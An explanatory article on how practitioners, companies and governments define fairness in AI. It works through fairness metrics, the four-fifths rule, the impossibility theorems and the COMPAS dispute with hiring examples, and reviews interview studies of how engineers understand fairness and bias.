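# How AI practitioners, companies and governments define fair AI, and whether their differences hinder shared principles

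## What is the claimed mismatch over fair AI, and why would it matter?

AI fairness is a field of computer science, law and ethics that studies how automated systems treat different people and groups. These systems help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, bail or a university place. Most of them learn patterns from records of past cases and their outcomes, then apply those patterns to new cases. Because no one writes out the rule by which such a system rejects an applicant, people cannot check it for prejudice by reading the rule. They have to state what fair treatment would look like and then test for it.

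Practitioners, the engineers and data scientists who design, build, test and deploy AI systems, have to turn "fair" into something they can check. Companies promise fairness to customers and the public. Governments and international bodies recommend it or, in areas such as employment, require it. *Navigating Fairness* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) collects some of the official wordings. Microsoft says that "AI systems should treat all people fairly". IBM stresses minimising bias, and Google recommends practical steps such as using representative datasets. Under Australia's AI Ethics Principles, systems should be inclusive and accessible and should not involve "unfair discrimination against individuals, communities or groups". The European Commission's wording also covers accessibility and unfair bias, and adds the involvement of stakeholders.

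Pant and colleagues compared these wordings with interviews of 22 practitioners, some of whom described a fair system as transparent, explainable or accurate. Companies and governments tend to list transparency and explainability separately from fairness. From this difference, Pant and colleagues inferred a misalignment that "may hinder the development of universally accepted principles" and lead to disparate approaches. This conjecture seems plausible, but the interviews did not test it. Pant and colleagues interviewed no regulators and nobody who wrote company principles, and they left a systematic mapping of practitioners' views onto official definitions to future research.

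It also runs together three claims that need separate evidence. (Institutions here means the companies, governments and international bodies that issue principles, standards or rules.)

- **A mismatch exists.** Practitioners and institutions mean different things by "fair AI", beyond differences of wording.
- **The mismatch changes practice.** Developers who understand fairness differently build or test their systems differently as a result.
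- **The mismatch blocks agreement.** Institutions fail to settle on shared principles because of it.

A developer may privately equate fairness with accuracy and still run whatever test the legal department prescribes. That mismatch would be real but harmless. Two teams may build very different systems because one had a tighter deadline or poorer data, rather than because they define fairness differently. Governments can sign a common principle without asking any engineer, or disagree over one for reasons no engineer shares. Pant and colleagues' interviews give some reason for caution about assuming that definitions shape practice, since most interviewees named mitigating bias as their main strategy, however they had described fairness.

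### From principle to threshold

People can disagree about what fairness means or about how to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, which no one can observe directly, and its operationalisation, the measurable thing that stands in for it. For example, income is a common stand-in for the construct of socioeconomic status, but a poor one for a student who earns almost nothing and comes from a wealthy family. Fairness is also a construct, and a contested one, because people understand it in several ways that sometimes conflict.

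The distinction extends to a ladder of four rungs. A fairness principle is a general commitment in words. A fairness definition states what must hold for a system to count as fair. A fairness metric is a number that tests the definition, and a threshold marks the value at which the number becomes a problem. For a tool that screens job applicants, the ladder might look like this:

| Rung | In the hiring tool | What can still divide people who agree so far |
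| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | The tool should treat applicants fairly | Whether to compare groups or individuals |
| Definition | No racial group should receive recommendations at a much lower rate than another | Whether to compare all applicants or only those with similar qualifications |
| Metric | A group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group | How low the ratio may fall |
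| Threshold | 0.8 | Which applicants to pool, and how to rule out chance |

The 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is under 80% of the highest group's. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to about 4.2 million real applications handled by pymetrics, a vendor of hiring algorithms. Applicants to its clients play online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks or speed of processing. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random profiles in its database. The model then classifies each applicant as recommended or not recommended.

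The models pass when all applications are pooled. They recommended 58.3% of White applicants' applications and 52.5% of Black applicants', a ratio of about 0.90, and researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. But when Bommasani and colleagues computed the ratio separately for each position, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants after a statistical correction for running many tests at once, and 17.6% failed without the correction. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed. Pooling can hide such failures. For example, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could show equal rates overall.

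So the vendor's researchers and the outside researchers used the same principle, definition, metric and threshold, but reached different verdicts because they pooled the applicants differently. Bommasani and colleagues have the stronger case here, since US guidance applies the test job by job. But a company could have announced in good faith that its tool met the four-fifths rule.

Disagreements over fairness metrics are harder to settle when they reflect different values. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, uses conditional demographic parity instead of plain demographic parity. Plain demographic parity requires each group to receive the favourable output at the same rate, while the conditional version compares rates within subsets of candidates. Suppose the men in a CV database have more years of management experience than the women. The plain metric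 would show the resulting gap in recommendations, but a version that compares only candidates with equal experience might show none. People who see the experience gap as a fact about qualifications will call the conditional metric more precise, while those who see it as a result of past discrimination will say that it hides the problem. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness metrics are really about values, and that conducting them in mathematical terms excludes the people whom the systems affect.

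Someone still has to choose a definition of fairness, and because ethics guidelines are so general, Ruf and Detyniecki's *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) provides a guide for making that choice. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), designers of fairness measures often quantify fairness without first spelling out what they mean by it. The metric in a company's code can therefore differ from the principle on its website even when nobody disagrees. Disagreement about metrics also does not by itself show disagreement about principles, which are the subject of Pant and colleagues' conjecture.

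### Groups, individuals and the law

Most broadly, fairness definitions divide into group and individual fairness. Group fairness compares statistics, such as selection rates or error rates, across groups defined by race, gender or another protected characteristic. Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar individuals similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) put this idea into mathematical form. Its definition requires a measure of how alike two people are for the task at hand, and similar outcomes for people who are close on that measure.

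The motive for individual fairness was that equal group rates can hide obvious unfairness. An employer could interview the best-qualified men and choose women at random at the same rate, achieving parity while passing over the women who deserved an interview. The weak point of individual fairness is that it needs a measure of similarity between people, which no one quite knows how to obtain. For example, whether a career break makes two applicants dissimilar is itself a question about fairness.

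Individual and group fairness can seem to conflict. In an example from Binns (2019), *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, an employer finds that its screening model favours men and adjusts it. A man who then misses out on an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Jacobs and Wallach treat the two kinds of fairness as conflicting understandings that differ over how much individual experience should count. Binns argues that they do not conflict in principle, and only appear to because of unstated assumptions about the purpose of the decision and the source of the inequality. If the women had fewer chances to build up a CV, for instance, a woman with a slightly thinner CV may be the man's equal in the respects that matter, and treating like cases alike would itself require the adjustment. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) also presents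 the two as complementary, with parity across attributes that should be irrelevant and consistency across those that are relevant.

Binns is probably right that one moral concern can lie behind both individual and group fairness, but people still disagree about which attributes are relevant, and the employer still has to answer the man. The division also appears outside academic papers. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that participants in interviews about algorithmic hiring overwhelmingly described individual fairness. The four-fifths rule, by contrast, compares groups. Yet the definition the study derived for job seekers, an equal probability of exposure for every qualified candidate regardless of sensitive attributes, would also produce equal rates across groups of qualified candidates, so how much the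 two camps differ depends a good deal on who counts as qualified.

Lawyers instead distinguish disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which means a neutral practice burdens one protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. US civil rights statutes on employment, housing and credit prohibit both, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. A system that disproportionately rejects application letters from people of one ethnicity could breach the ban on indirect discrimination, but the ban provides no clear-cut rule, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025).

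A failed four-fifths test therefore does not settle a US case. *PopResume* (2026) points out that a failed test shows a disparity without identifying its cause. Liability then depends on whether the disparity arises through something the business legitimately needs. A necessary language test can produce the same ratio as selection by postcode.

For developers, the two legal ideas can conflict. Deleting the column for race or gender, the obvious way to avoid disparate treatment, is insufficient according to Ruf and Detyniecki because other data often serve as proxies for it. The games at pymetrics did not overtly contain demographic information, yet the disparities still appeared. Taking race into account to correct them carries its own legal risk. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven refused to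 certify a promotion exam for firefighters because the results would have had a disparate impact. The US Supreme Court held that the refusal was itself disparate treatment of the white firefighters who might have won promotion, and that an employer needs a strong showing of likely liability before it takes such a step.

The balance between the two is also shifting. A 2025 executive order put disparate-impact liability under scrutiny. By October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, was close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on the subject, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

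### Two senses of "bias"

Many people define fair AI as unbiased AI, but "bias" has more than one meaning. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, an injustice in the world that even accurate data will record. A lender's records would be statistically biased if, for example, they omitted loans that immigrants repaid through informal channels and so understated how reliably those borrowers repay. Better sampling and measurement can reduce statistical bias, but societal bias may have no technical remedy.

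A tool might predict which applicants will earn promotion at a firm that seldom promotes women. If its predictions are perfect, it has no statistical bias, but it will repeat the firm's pattern in the next round of hiring.

The standards document ISO/IEC TR 24027 also gives "bias" a neutral sense, defining it as a "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups", which covers desirable differences as well as harmful ones. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) quotes this definition and notes that research papers tend to use "bias" and "unfairness" interchangeably. *Defining bias in AI-systems* (2025) objects to this because treating people differently, for example according to their needs in a classroom, is sometimes fair.

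This complicates counting how many practitioners agree with institutions. An engineer and a regulator may both say that a fair system is an unbiased one, but the engineer may be thinking of unrepresentative data and the regulator of unequal opportunity. An engineer who says that fairness means accuracy may have statistical bias in mind, which is closer to the official wording than it sounds.

### Who has a stake in the answer

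If the mismatch is real, a developer will build a system to meet a test of fairness that someone else will later reject. The employer in Binns's example needs to be able to tell the man it turned down why it chose its metric, and a principle such as "treat all people fairly" doesn't give it a reason.

A regulator needs to know where the mismatch lies to write rules that address it. New York City regulates hiring algorithms through its Local Law 144, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official guidance does not address whether to compute impact ratios across all positions or separately for each one. More agreement on principles would not settle that question. If the mismatch lies in what developers understand by fairness, training or clearer definitions might help. If it lies in details of measurement, a regulator can settle them by specifying the calculation.

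The people a system rejects have the most at stake and usually the least information. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received no recommendation for any of them, more than chance would predict. They were probably suited to some jobs, because when the researchers ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, each received at least 52 recommendations. A ratio between racial groups cannot detect this harm, because it can affect individuals of any race. The definition of fairness that the people who built, bought and regulated the system had in mind determines whether a rejected applicant has a complaint, and whether it concerns her group, her own qualifications or the vendor's hold over so many employers at once.

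## Why can one system not meet every definition of fairness?

A hiring tool can pass one common test of fairness and fail another on the same records, without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a tool screens two groups of 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified applicants in group A and 20 in group B. In each group, the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

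| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified, recommended (true positives, TP) | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified, not recommended (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified, recommended (false positives, FP) | 5 | 8 |
| Unqualified, not recommended (true negatives, TN) | 45 | 72 |
| All recommendations | 45 | 24 |

The share of a group that is truly qualified is its base rate, here 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

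### Five definitions and one tool

Demographic parity compares selection rates, and the four-fifths rule is a looser version of it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed two definitions that compare people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of being recommended, whichever group they belong to. Equalised odds also requires that unqualified applicants have the same chance of being recommended by mistake.

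Predictive parity requires that recommended applicants be equally likely to be qualified in each group. Equal accuracy requires the tool to be right about the same share of people in each group. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) defines equal accuracy and several of the other definitions.

| Definition | What must match across groups | Formula | Group A | Group B |
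| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 45% | 24% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | TPR and false positive rate (FPR) | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 89% | 67% |
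| Equal accuracy | Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 85% | 88% |

The developer, a hiring manager and an auditor can all use correct figures and still judge the tool differently. The developer can say that it treats equally qualified people in both groups alike, as equalised odds requires. The hiring manager may object on the basis of predictive parity, because one in three of the people it recommends from group B is unqualified, compared with one in nine from group A. The auditor divides 24 by 45, gets 53% and flags the tool under the four-fifths rule, which is based on demographic parity.

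Someone who equates fairness with accuracy, as some of Pant and colleagues' interviewees seem to, would see little wrong with this tool. It is slightly more accurate for group B, even though that group gets fewer recommendations, because it is right about 90% of unqualified applicants but only 80% of qualified ones, and a larger share of group B is unqualified. Accuracy is easy to misread in this way. For example, a tool that recommended nobody would be right about 80% of group B and 50% of group A.

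The definitions also need different data. Demographic parity compares selection rates, which an auditor can compute from a list of applicants and decisions. To check equalised odds, the auditor must also know which applicants were qualified, including those the employer turned down and never saw at work. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) links demographic parity's simpler data needs to its adoption in many legal and professional frameworks. The four-fifths rule is one example, although the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that the guidelines behind it rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law.

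Even a perfectly accurate tool would fail demographic parity, though it would satisfy every other definition in the table. It would recommend all 50 qualified members of group A, all 20 of group B and nobody else, so its four-fifths ratio would fall from 53% to 40%. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in demographic parity, because a perfect prediction of the true outcome hardly seems discriminatory. But their argument depends on how the true outcome is recorded, and a record of past promotions may itself be unjust.

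### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave an identity that connects predictive parity with the two error rates. It follows from counting. A group of n people with base rate p contains n × p qualified members, and the tool finds a share TPR of them. It also contains n × (1 − p) unqualified members, and the tool wrongly recommends a share FPR of those:

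TP = n × p × TPR

FP = n × (1 − p) × FPR

Dividing the second line by the first gives the ratio of wrong to right recommendations:

FP / TP = (1 − p)/p × FPR/TPR

Since PPV is the share of recommendations that are right, the same ratio is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the identity:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

For group A this is 50/50 × 5/40 × 0.8 = 0.10, and for group B it is 20/80 × 8/16 × 0.8 = 0.10, as in the example.

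The term p/(1 − p) is the odds that a member of the group is qualified. These odds are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, and the developer cannot change them by adjusting the tool. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, the false positive rate in group A must therefore be four times the rate in group B. The only useful tool that avoids this difference is one that never recommends an unqualified applicant, because its false positive rate is zero whatever the base rates are.

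Suppose the employer requires predictive parity and still wants to find 80% of the qualified applicants. Group B's false positive rate must then fall to 2.5%, which means 2 mistaken recommendations instead of 8. Of the 18 recommendations in group B, 16 would be correct, or 89%, the same as in group A. But equalised odds would fail, and the four-fifths ratio would drop to 18/45, or 40%.

The employer could instead aim to pass the four-fifths rule by recommending 36 people from group B. Only 20 people in the group are qualified, so at least 16 of the 36 would be unqualified, and PPV could not exceed 56%. Or the employer could cut group A's recommendations from 45 to 30. If about the same proportion of these recommendations were correct, about 27 of group A's 50 qualified applicants would be recommended. Qualified people in group A would then be the ones with a complaint, because 54% of them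 would be recommended, compared with 80% in group B.

Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict even more directly. A group with base rate p has a selection rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is the difference in their base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. With unequal base rates, the gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means the tool recommends qualified and unqualified people equally often.

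Some pairs of definitions can be satisfied together. If the tool recommended 18 people from each group, and 16 of the 18 were qualified in each group, it would satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity. But it would find only 32% of group A's qualified applicants, compared with 80% of group B's. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) found, among seven common measures, 12 combinations to which no other measure can be added without a conflict. Seven of these combinations contain two measures and five contain three.

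### The theorem for risk scores

Many tools give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three fairness conditions for such tools. Calibration within groups means that, among the people in a group who get a score of 70%, 70% have the property the tool is predicting. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who lack it.

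Their theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. A short argument shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. That average is also p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, where s₁ and s₀ are the average scores of people with and without the property. Balance makes s₁ and s₀ the same in both groups. So in each group:

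p × (1 − s₁) = (1 − p) × s₀

If s₁ is less than 1, this equation gives p/(1 − p) = s₀/(1 − s₁), so the two groups must have the same base rate. If s₁ equals 1, s₀ must be 0 and every prediction is perfect. The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a panel of human interviewers as much as to software.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces similar results to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

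Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions but do not guarantee it. In an invented insurance example from Ruf and Detyniecki, a third of both men's and women's claims are fraudulent, but the tool clears 79% of the men's honest claims and only 57% of the women's. Developers also cannot safely equalize base rates by editing the data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues that tried this by resampling. The result looked fair on the usual metrics, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from an audit study.

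### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's accompanying article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years, and counted any score above 4 as "higher risk". Its tables cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants. The accuracy and base rates below are calculated from the counts in those tables.

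| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Low risk, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those scored higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Reoffended, among all (base rate) | 51% | 39% |

In COMPAS a positive output is unfavourable, so a false positive may deprive someone of their freedom, whereas in hiring a false negative harms the applicant. ProPublica's case rested mainly on the error rates in the first two rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied by comparing predictive values, as in the third row. A higher-risk score was about equally likely to be correct for either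 race, so the tool was fair by the standard of predictive parity.

Both sides were right about what they measured. Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS roughly satisfies predictive parity at the cutoff ProPublica used and at higher ones, and that the gap in error rates persists at a cutoff of 7, which some critics preferred. Because the two groups had different base rates (51% and 39%), a score with predictive parity had to produce some gap. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value (61%, its overall figure) and true positive rate (63%, also overall) in both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%, by Chouldechova's identity.

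The figures also have weaknesses. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. More fundamentally, the data record arrests, not offences. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the gap in base rates partly reflects policing, and this distorts both sides' calculations.

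### How far approximation helps

The theorems concern exact equality, which hardly anyone demands. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values to differ between groups by up to five percentage points. They found many combinations of values that satisfy all three conditions when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. The conditions are easier to meet when base rates are near 50% and the tool has a high predictive value and selects only a small share of people.

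They then tested five real datasets, on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes. For each of 32 pairings of an outcome with a sensitive attribute, they searched for a group of people whose selection would approximately meet all three conditions. Only three pairings had no solution, whatever the size of the group selected. One was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. In a dataset on travel times, the gap between racial groups was slightly larger, but a solution existed because the base rates were closer to 50%.

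This is good evidence that the impossibility theorems matter less in practice than their name suggests. But the search used the true outcomes, which a real tool has to predict. It shows that fair selections exist, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that makes them. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved that approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Their theorem does not set a threshold for "nearly", and Bell and colleagues' results suggest that the requirement is often fairly loose.

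The hiring example can just about meet a five-point tolerance, even though its gap of 30 points is well outside the recommended range. Suppose the tool improves, so that it still finds 80% of the qualified people in each group but wrongly recommends only 3 people from group A and 2 from group B, instead of 5 and 8. The false positive rates are then 6% and 2.5%, and the predictive values 93% and 89%. Under a five-point tolerance, the tool is fair on all three measures. But someone who compares ratios will see that an unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to be recommended. The tool also does worse on the four-fifths rule than before, because it now recommends 43 people from group A and 18 from group B, a ratio of 42%.

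Meeting demographic parity as well is harder. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a trained model's outputs to come as close as possible to meeting demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. In the paper's experiments, the method improved fairness on the different definitions at once, with little loss of performance. The results may still fall short of what a regulator or a rejected applicant would accept on each definition.

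Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why accuracy helps. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, the weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance between them always equals a fixed "total unfairness budget":

budget = mean squared error × (group A's share of the qualified − group A's share of the unqualified)

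In the hiring example, group A makes up 71% of the qualified applicants and 38% of the unqualified. The original tool's error rates are the same for both groups, so all of the total unfairness is in its predictive values. Adjusting the tool without making it more accurate can only move unfairness from one measure to another. Making it less accurate increases the total, as many standard fairness methods did in Elzayn and Goldin's experiments. However, unfairness against one group can cancel unfairness against the other in this total, so a small total may hide large unfairness against both.

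Other ways around the conflict change the setting. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar that calibrates the scores and separately equalises the error rates of the decisions based on them. The 2026 paper also proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold in a model where people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. An employer with a fixed set of applications can sometimes use the first approach, but not the second.

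### What the mathematics leaves open

None of these results shows which metric is right, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Ruf and Detyniecki offer a rule of thumb that when a positive output leads to punishment, fairness usually depends more on predictive value. By that rule, Northpointe had the better argument. But Chouldechova shows that under a simple policy of harsher penalties for high-risk scores, the false positive rates determine how much more people who would not reoffend are punished in one group than in the other. With ProPublica's figures, if a higher-risk score added a year in custody, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average two and a half months more than White ones, even if the score were well calibrated.

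People also disagree about what the base rates mean, as with the experience gap in the CV database. *Getting Fairness Right* (Ruf, Boutharouite and Detyniecki, 2020) describes two worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the tool should reflect the 20% in group B, which favours equalised odds or predictive parity. Under "we're all equal", the tool should correct for that 20%, which favours demographic parity. More data about applicants will not necessarily settle which view is right, because people can agree on how a gap arose and still disagree about whether this employer should make up for it.

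Using every metric at once does not avoid the choice either. Smola and Smola prove that whenever the groups' data differ at all, a system that meets every criterion on a finite list will fail some other criterion. The result is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every statistical difference as a possible violation, including many that nobody would call unfair, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

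*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) objects to treating fairness as a matter of isolated decisions and argues for substantive rather than formal fairness. In the hiring case, that might mean asking why only 20 members of group B are qualified and paying for training. This is a sensible response to the theorems because it aims to change the base rates, but the employer still has to pick someone from this year's applicants.

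For Pant and colleagues' conjecture, this means that clearing up misunderstandings cannot settle every disagreement about fairness. A developer who favours equalised odds and a regulator who favours the four-fifths rule could understand each other perfectly, share all their data and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the same tool is fair. To agree, they would have to make a value judgement about who should bear the harm from its mistakes.

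## What do practitioners say fair AI is?

When researchers ask what makes an AI system fair, most practitioners talk about bias, data or accuracy. Hardly anyone answers with demographic parity, equalised odds or predictive parity, and practitioners rarely say who should bear the harm from a system's mistakes. Interview studies from 2021 to 2025 are fairly consistent on this but less clear about the reason, because someone who has never heard of demographic parity can give the same answer as someone who has considered and rejected it.

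### Absence of bias or a list of good qualities

Pant and colleagues asked 22 practitioners what fair AI is. All had technical jobs, mostly as machine-learning engineers, AI engineers or data scientists. Thirteen lived in Australia, three in Nepal and the rest in six other countries. The researchers planned the interviews between July and October 2023 and held them over Zoom. They recruited only people who had come across fairness problems at work, and they gave no definition of fairness so that each person would offer their own interpretation.

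Ten people described a fair system as one without bias. A data scientist said, "A fair model is a model which is not skewed and not biased." Thirteen people, including one of those ten, named qualities that a fair system should have. Five of them said accuracy and four said transparency or explainability. One person each mentioned reproducibility, a good amount of data and proper algorithms. (The paper lists one more person in this group without reporting which quality he had in mind.)

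These labels leave out some of what people meant. The man who asked for proper algorithms wanted them to "support you to treat your groups fairly", which sounds a lot like group fairness. One of the five who said accuracy worried that a system might work on its training data but fail on new data. This is an ordinary engineering concern, but it becomes a fairness problem when the new data come from people missing from the training data. Another said that a fair model should be 100% accurate. He had a point, as the hiring example showed, but once a tool makes mistakes, its overall accuracy doesn't show which group they affect.

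The order of the questions probably affected the answers. The interview guide puts a long block of questions about "AI/ML bias" before the questions about "fair AI/ML", so some of the ten may have said "no bias" because they had just spent several minutes discussing it. If so, it is more striking that the other twelve left bias out of their definitions.

Ryan and colleagues (2023) heard similar views in earlier interviews with 18 people who worked in machine learning or human-computer interaction. According to Pant and colleagues, those participants mostly connected fairness with preventing biased decisions, and a few said a fair system has to be transparent.

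### Different definitions, similar remedies

Practitioners who defined fairness differently reported doing much the same work. The counts below come from Pant and colleagues' lists of participants for each theme. The man who gave both kinds of answer is counted in both columns.

| What interviewees reported | Fairness as absence of bias (10 people) | Fairness as desirable qualities (13 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
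| Mitigating bias in any way | 10 | 11 |
| Mitigating bias by balancing datasets | 9 | 9 |
| Testing the system to detect bias | 3 | 7 |
| Checking for inaccuracy | 3 | 5 |
| Trouble obtaining suitable data | 7 | 8 |
| Trouble understanding bias or fairness | 6 | 5 |

Of the 22, 17 said they balance their datasets, typically through data augmentation, which creates new training examples by altering existing ones. One woman who worked with audio stretched and compressed her recordings to get more examples of the kinds she lacked. Fourteen people had trouble obtaining suitable data, the most common obstacle in both groups. Data can be expensive, another team may collect it, and some kinds of people seldom appear in it. An engineer on projects about the human body found it hard to get data on very heavy people.

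How practitioners define fairness in interviews seems only weakly linked to what they do about it, even where one would expect the link to be strongest. All five people who equated fairness with accuracy said they balance datasets, but only two said they check accuracy to make sure a system is fair. Four people defined fairness as transparency or explainability, yet the paper's strategies do not include explaining a system's decisions. These are the interviewees' own accounts, and "balancing a dataset" can cover work of very different quality.

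When asked what happens when a system is unfair, 11 people mentioned financial losses for the organisation and 10 mentioned a flawed product. Only four mentioned emotional distress or discrimination. Many of these practitioners seem to think of unfairness as a kind of defect, which may explain why some say a fair system is accurate or reproducible and look for the cause of unfairness in the data.

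### What "bias" means to them

*What Do AI/ML Practitioners Think About AI/ML Bias?* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers to questions about bias from the same interviews. Twelve people described bias as a system's preference for one thing over another. Eighteen described it in terms of unsuitable data, and two mentioned unsuitable algorithms. Eight people spoke of both preference and data.

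The participant numbers match across the two papers, so one can check what the ten people who defined fairness as the absence of bias meant by "bias". Five talked only about unsuitable data. They seem to consider a system fair if it learned from a representative sample, which is close to the absence of statistical bias and leaves out societal bias. The other five said that a biased system favours something. Their description can cover discrimination against people, but it also fits a weather model that predicts too much sunshine.

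Pant and colleagues quote an IBM definition that attributes AI bias to human biases that skew the training data or the algorithm. That definition names causes, so it doesn't support their argument that practitioners have the more comprehensive view because definitions like IBM's often leave causes out. The clearer difference is that IBM traces bias back to people and mentions harm, while the practitioners' answers, at least as the paper groups them, cover only the system and its data.

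### Answers that change during the interview

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. They recruited five through personal contacts and the rest through an open call on LinkedIn. Their messages asked for experience with AI projects and did not mention fairness, so their sample is probably a better guide to ordinary developers than one limited to people with experience of fairness cases.

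The researchers sorted the definitions into three themes, and one person could count under more than one. Twelve people defined fairness through the quality of data and outcomes. A software project manager, for example, called data "the backbone of the project" and wanted a balanced amount of it. Ten defined it through the model's behaviour, especially whether sensitive attributes such as gender influence its decisions. Four spoke of ethics and operations, meaning responsible and transparent work from development to production, though one of them said of fairness, "I don't have a quantification for it".

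Some participants worked out their answers during the interview. A research and development specialist said "first time I hear about fairness" and, after some guidance, described it as keeping sensitive attributes out of a model's decisions. An AI researcher said fairness is when data is accurate. When asked for an example of a fairness concern, he said a model was fair if its accuracy on a covid-19 dataset was above 80%. The interviewers then defined fairness for him as no discrimination against individuals or groups based on attributes such as race, gender or social status, and gave the example of an AI system that favours wealthy people. His later answers were richer and fitted the questions better.

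This help was reasonable, since the interviewers had many more questions to get through, but it makes the counts hard to interpret. The specialist's eventual answer resembles the definition the interviewers gave to people who did not know the term. The largest group, the twelve in the data theme, includes people who worry about who is missing from a dataset, but also the researcher with the 80% rule, who had confused fairness with accuracy. Boufaied and colleagues describe participants as moving from initial confusion to a more nuanced understanding, but the interviewers may have caused some of that change.

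Practitioners' examples from their work are more informative than their definitions. An AI engineer in Ecuador found that a model trained on a US dataset kept making mistakes with Black people there. A machine-learning engineer removed gender and city from a model's inputs and judged the result fairer. A data scientist at a telecommunications company raised a fairness concern about customers with incomes above ten million dollars, whom he could not model because he had too few examples of them. He was applying much the same idea of representation as the engineer in Ecuador, but to a group that is not disadvantaged.

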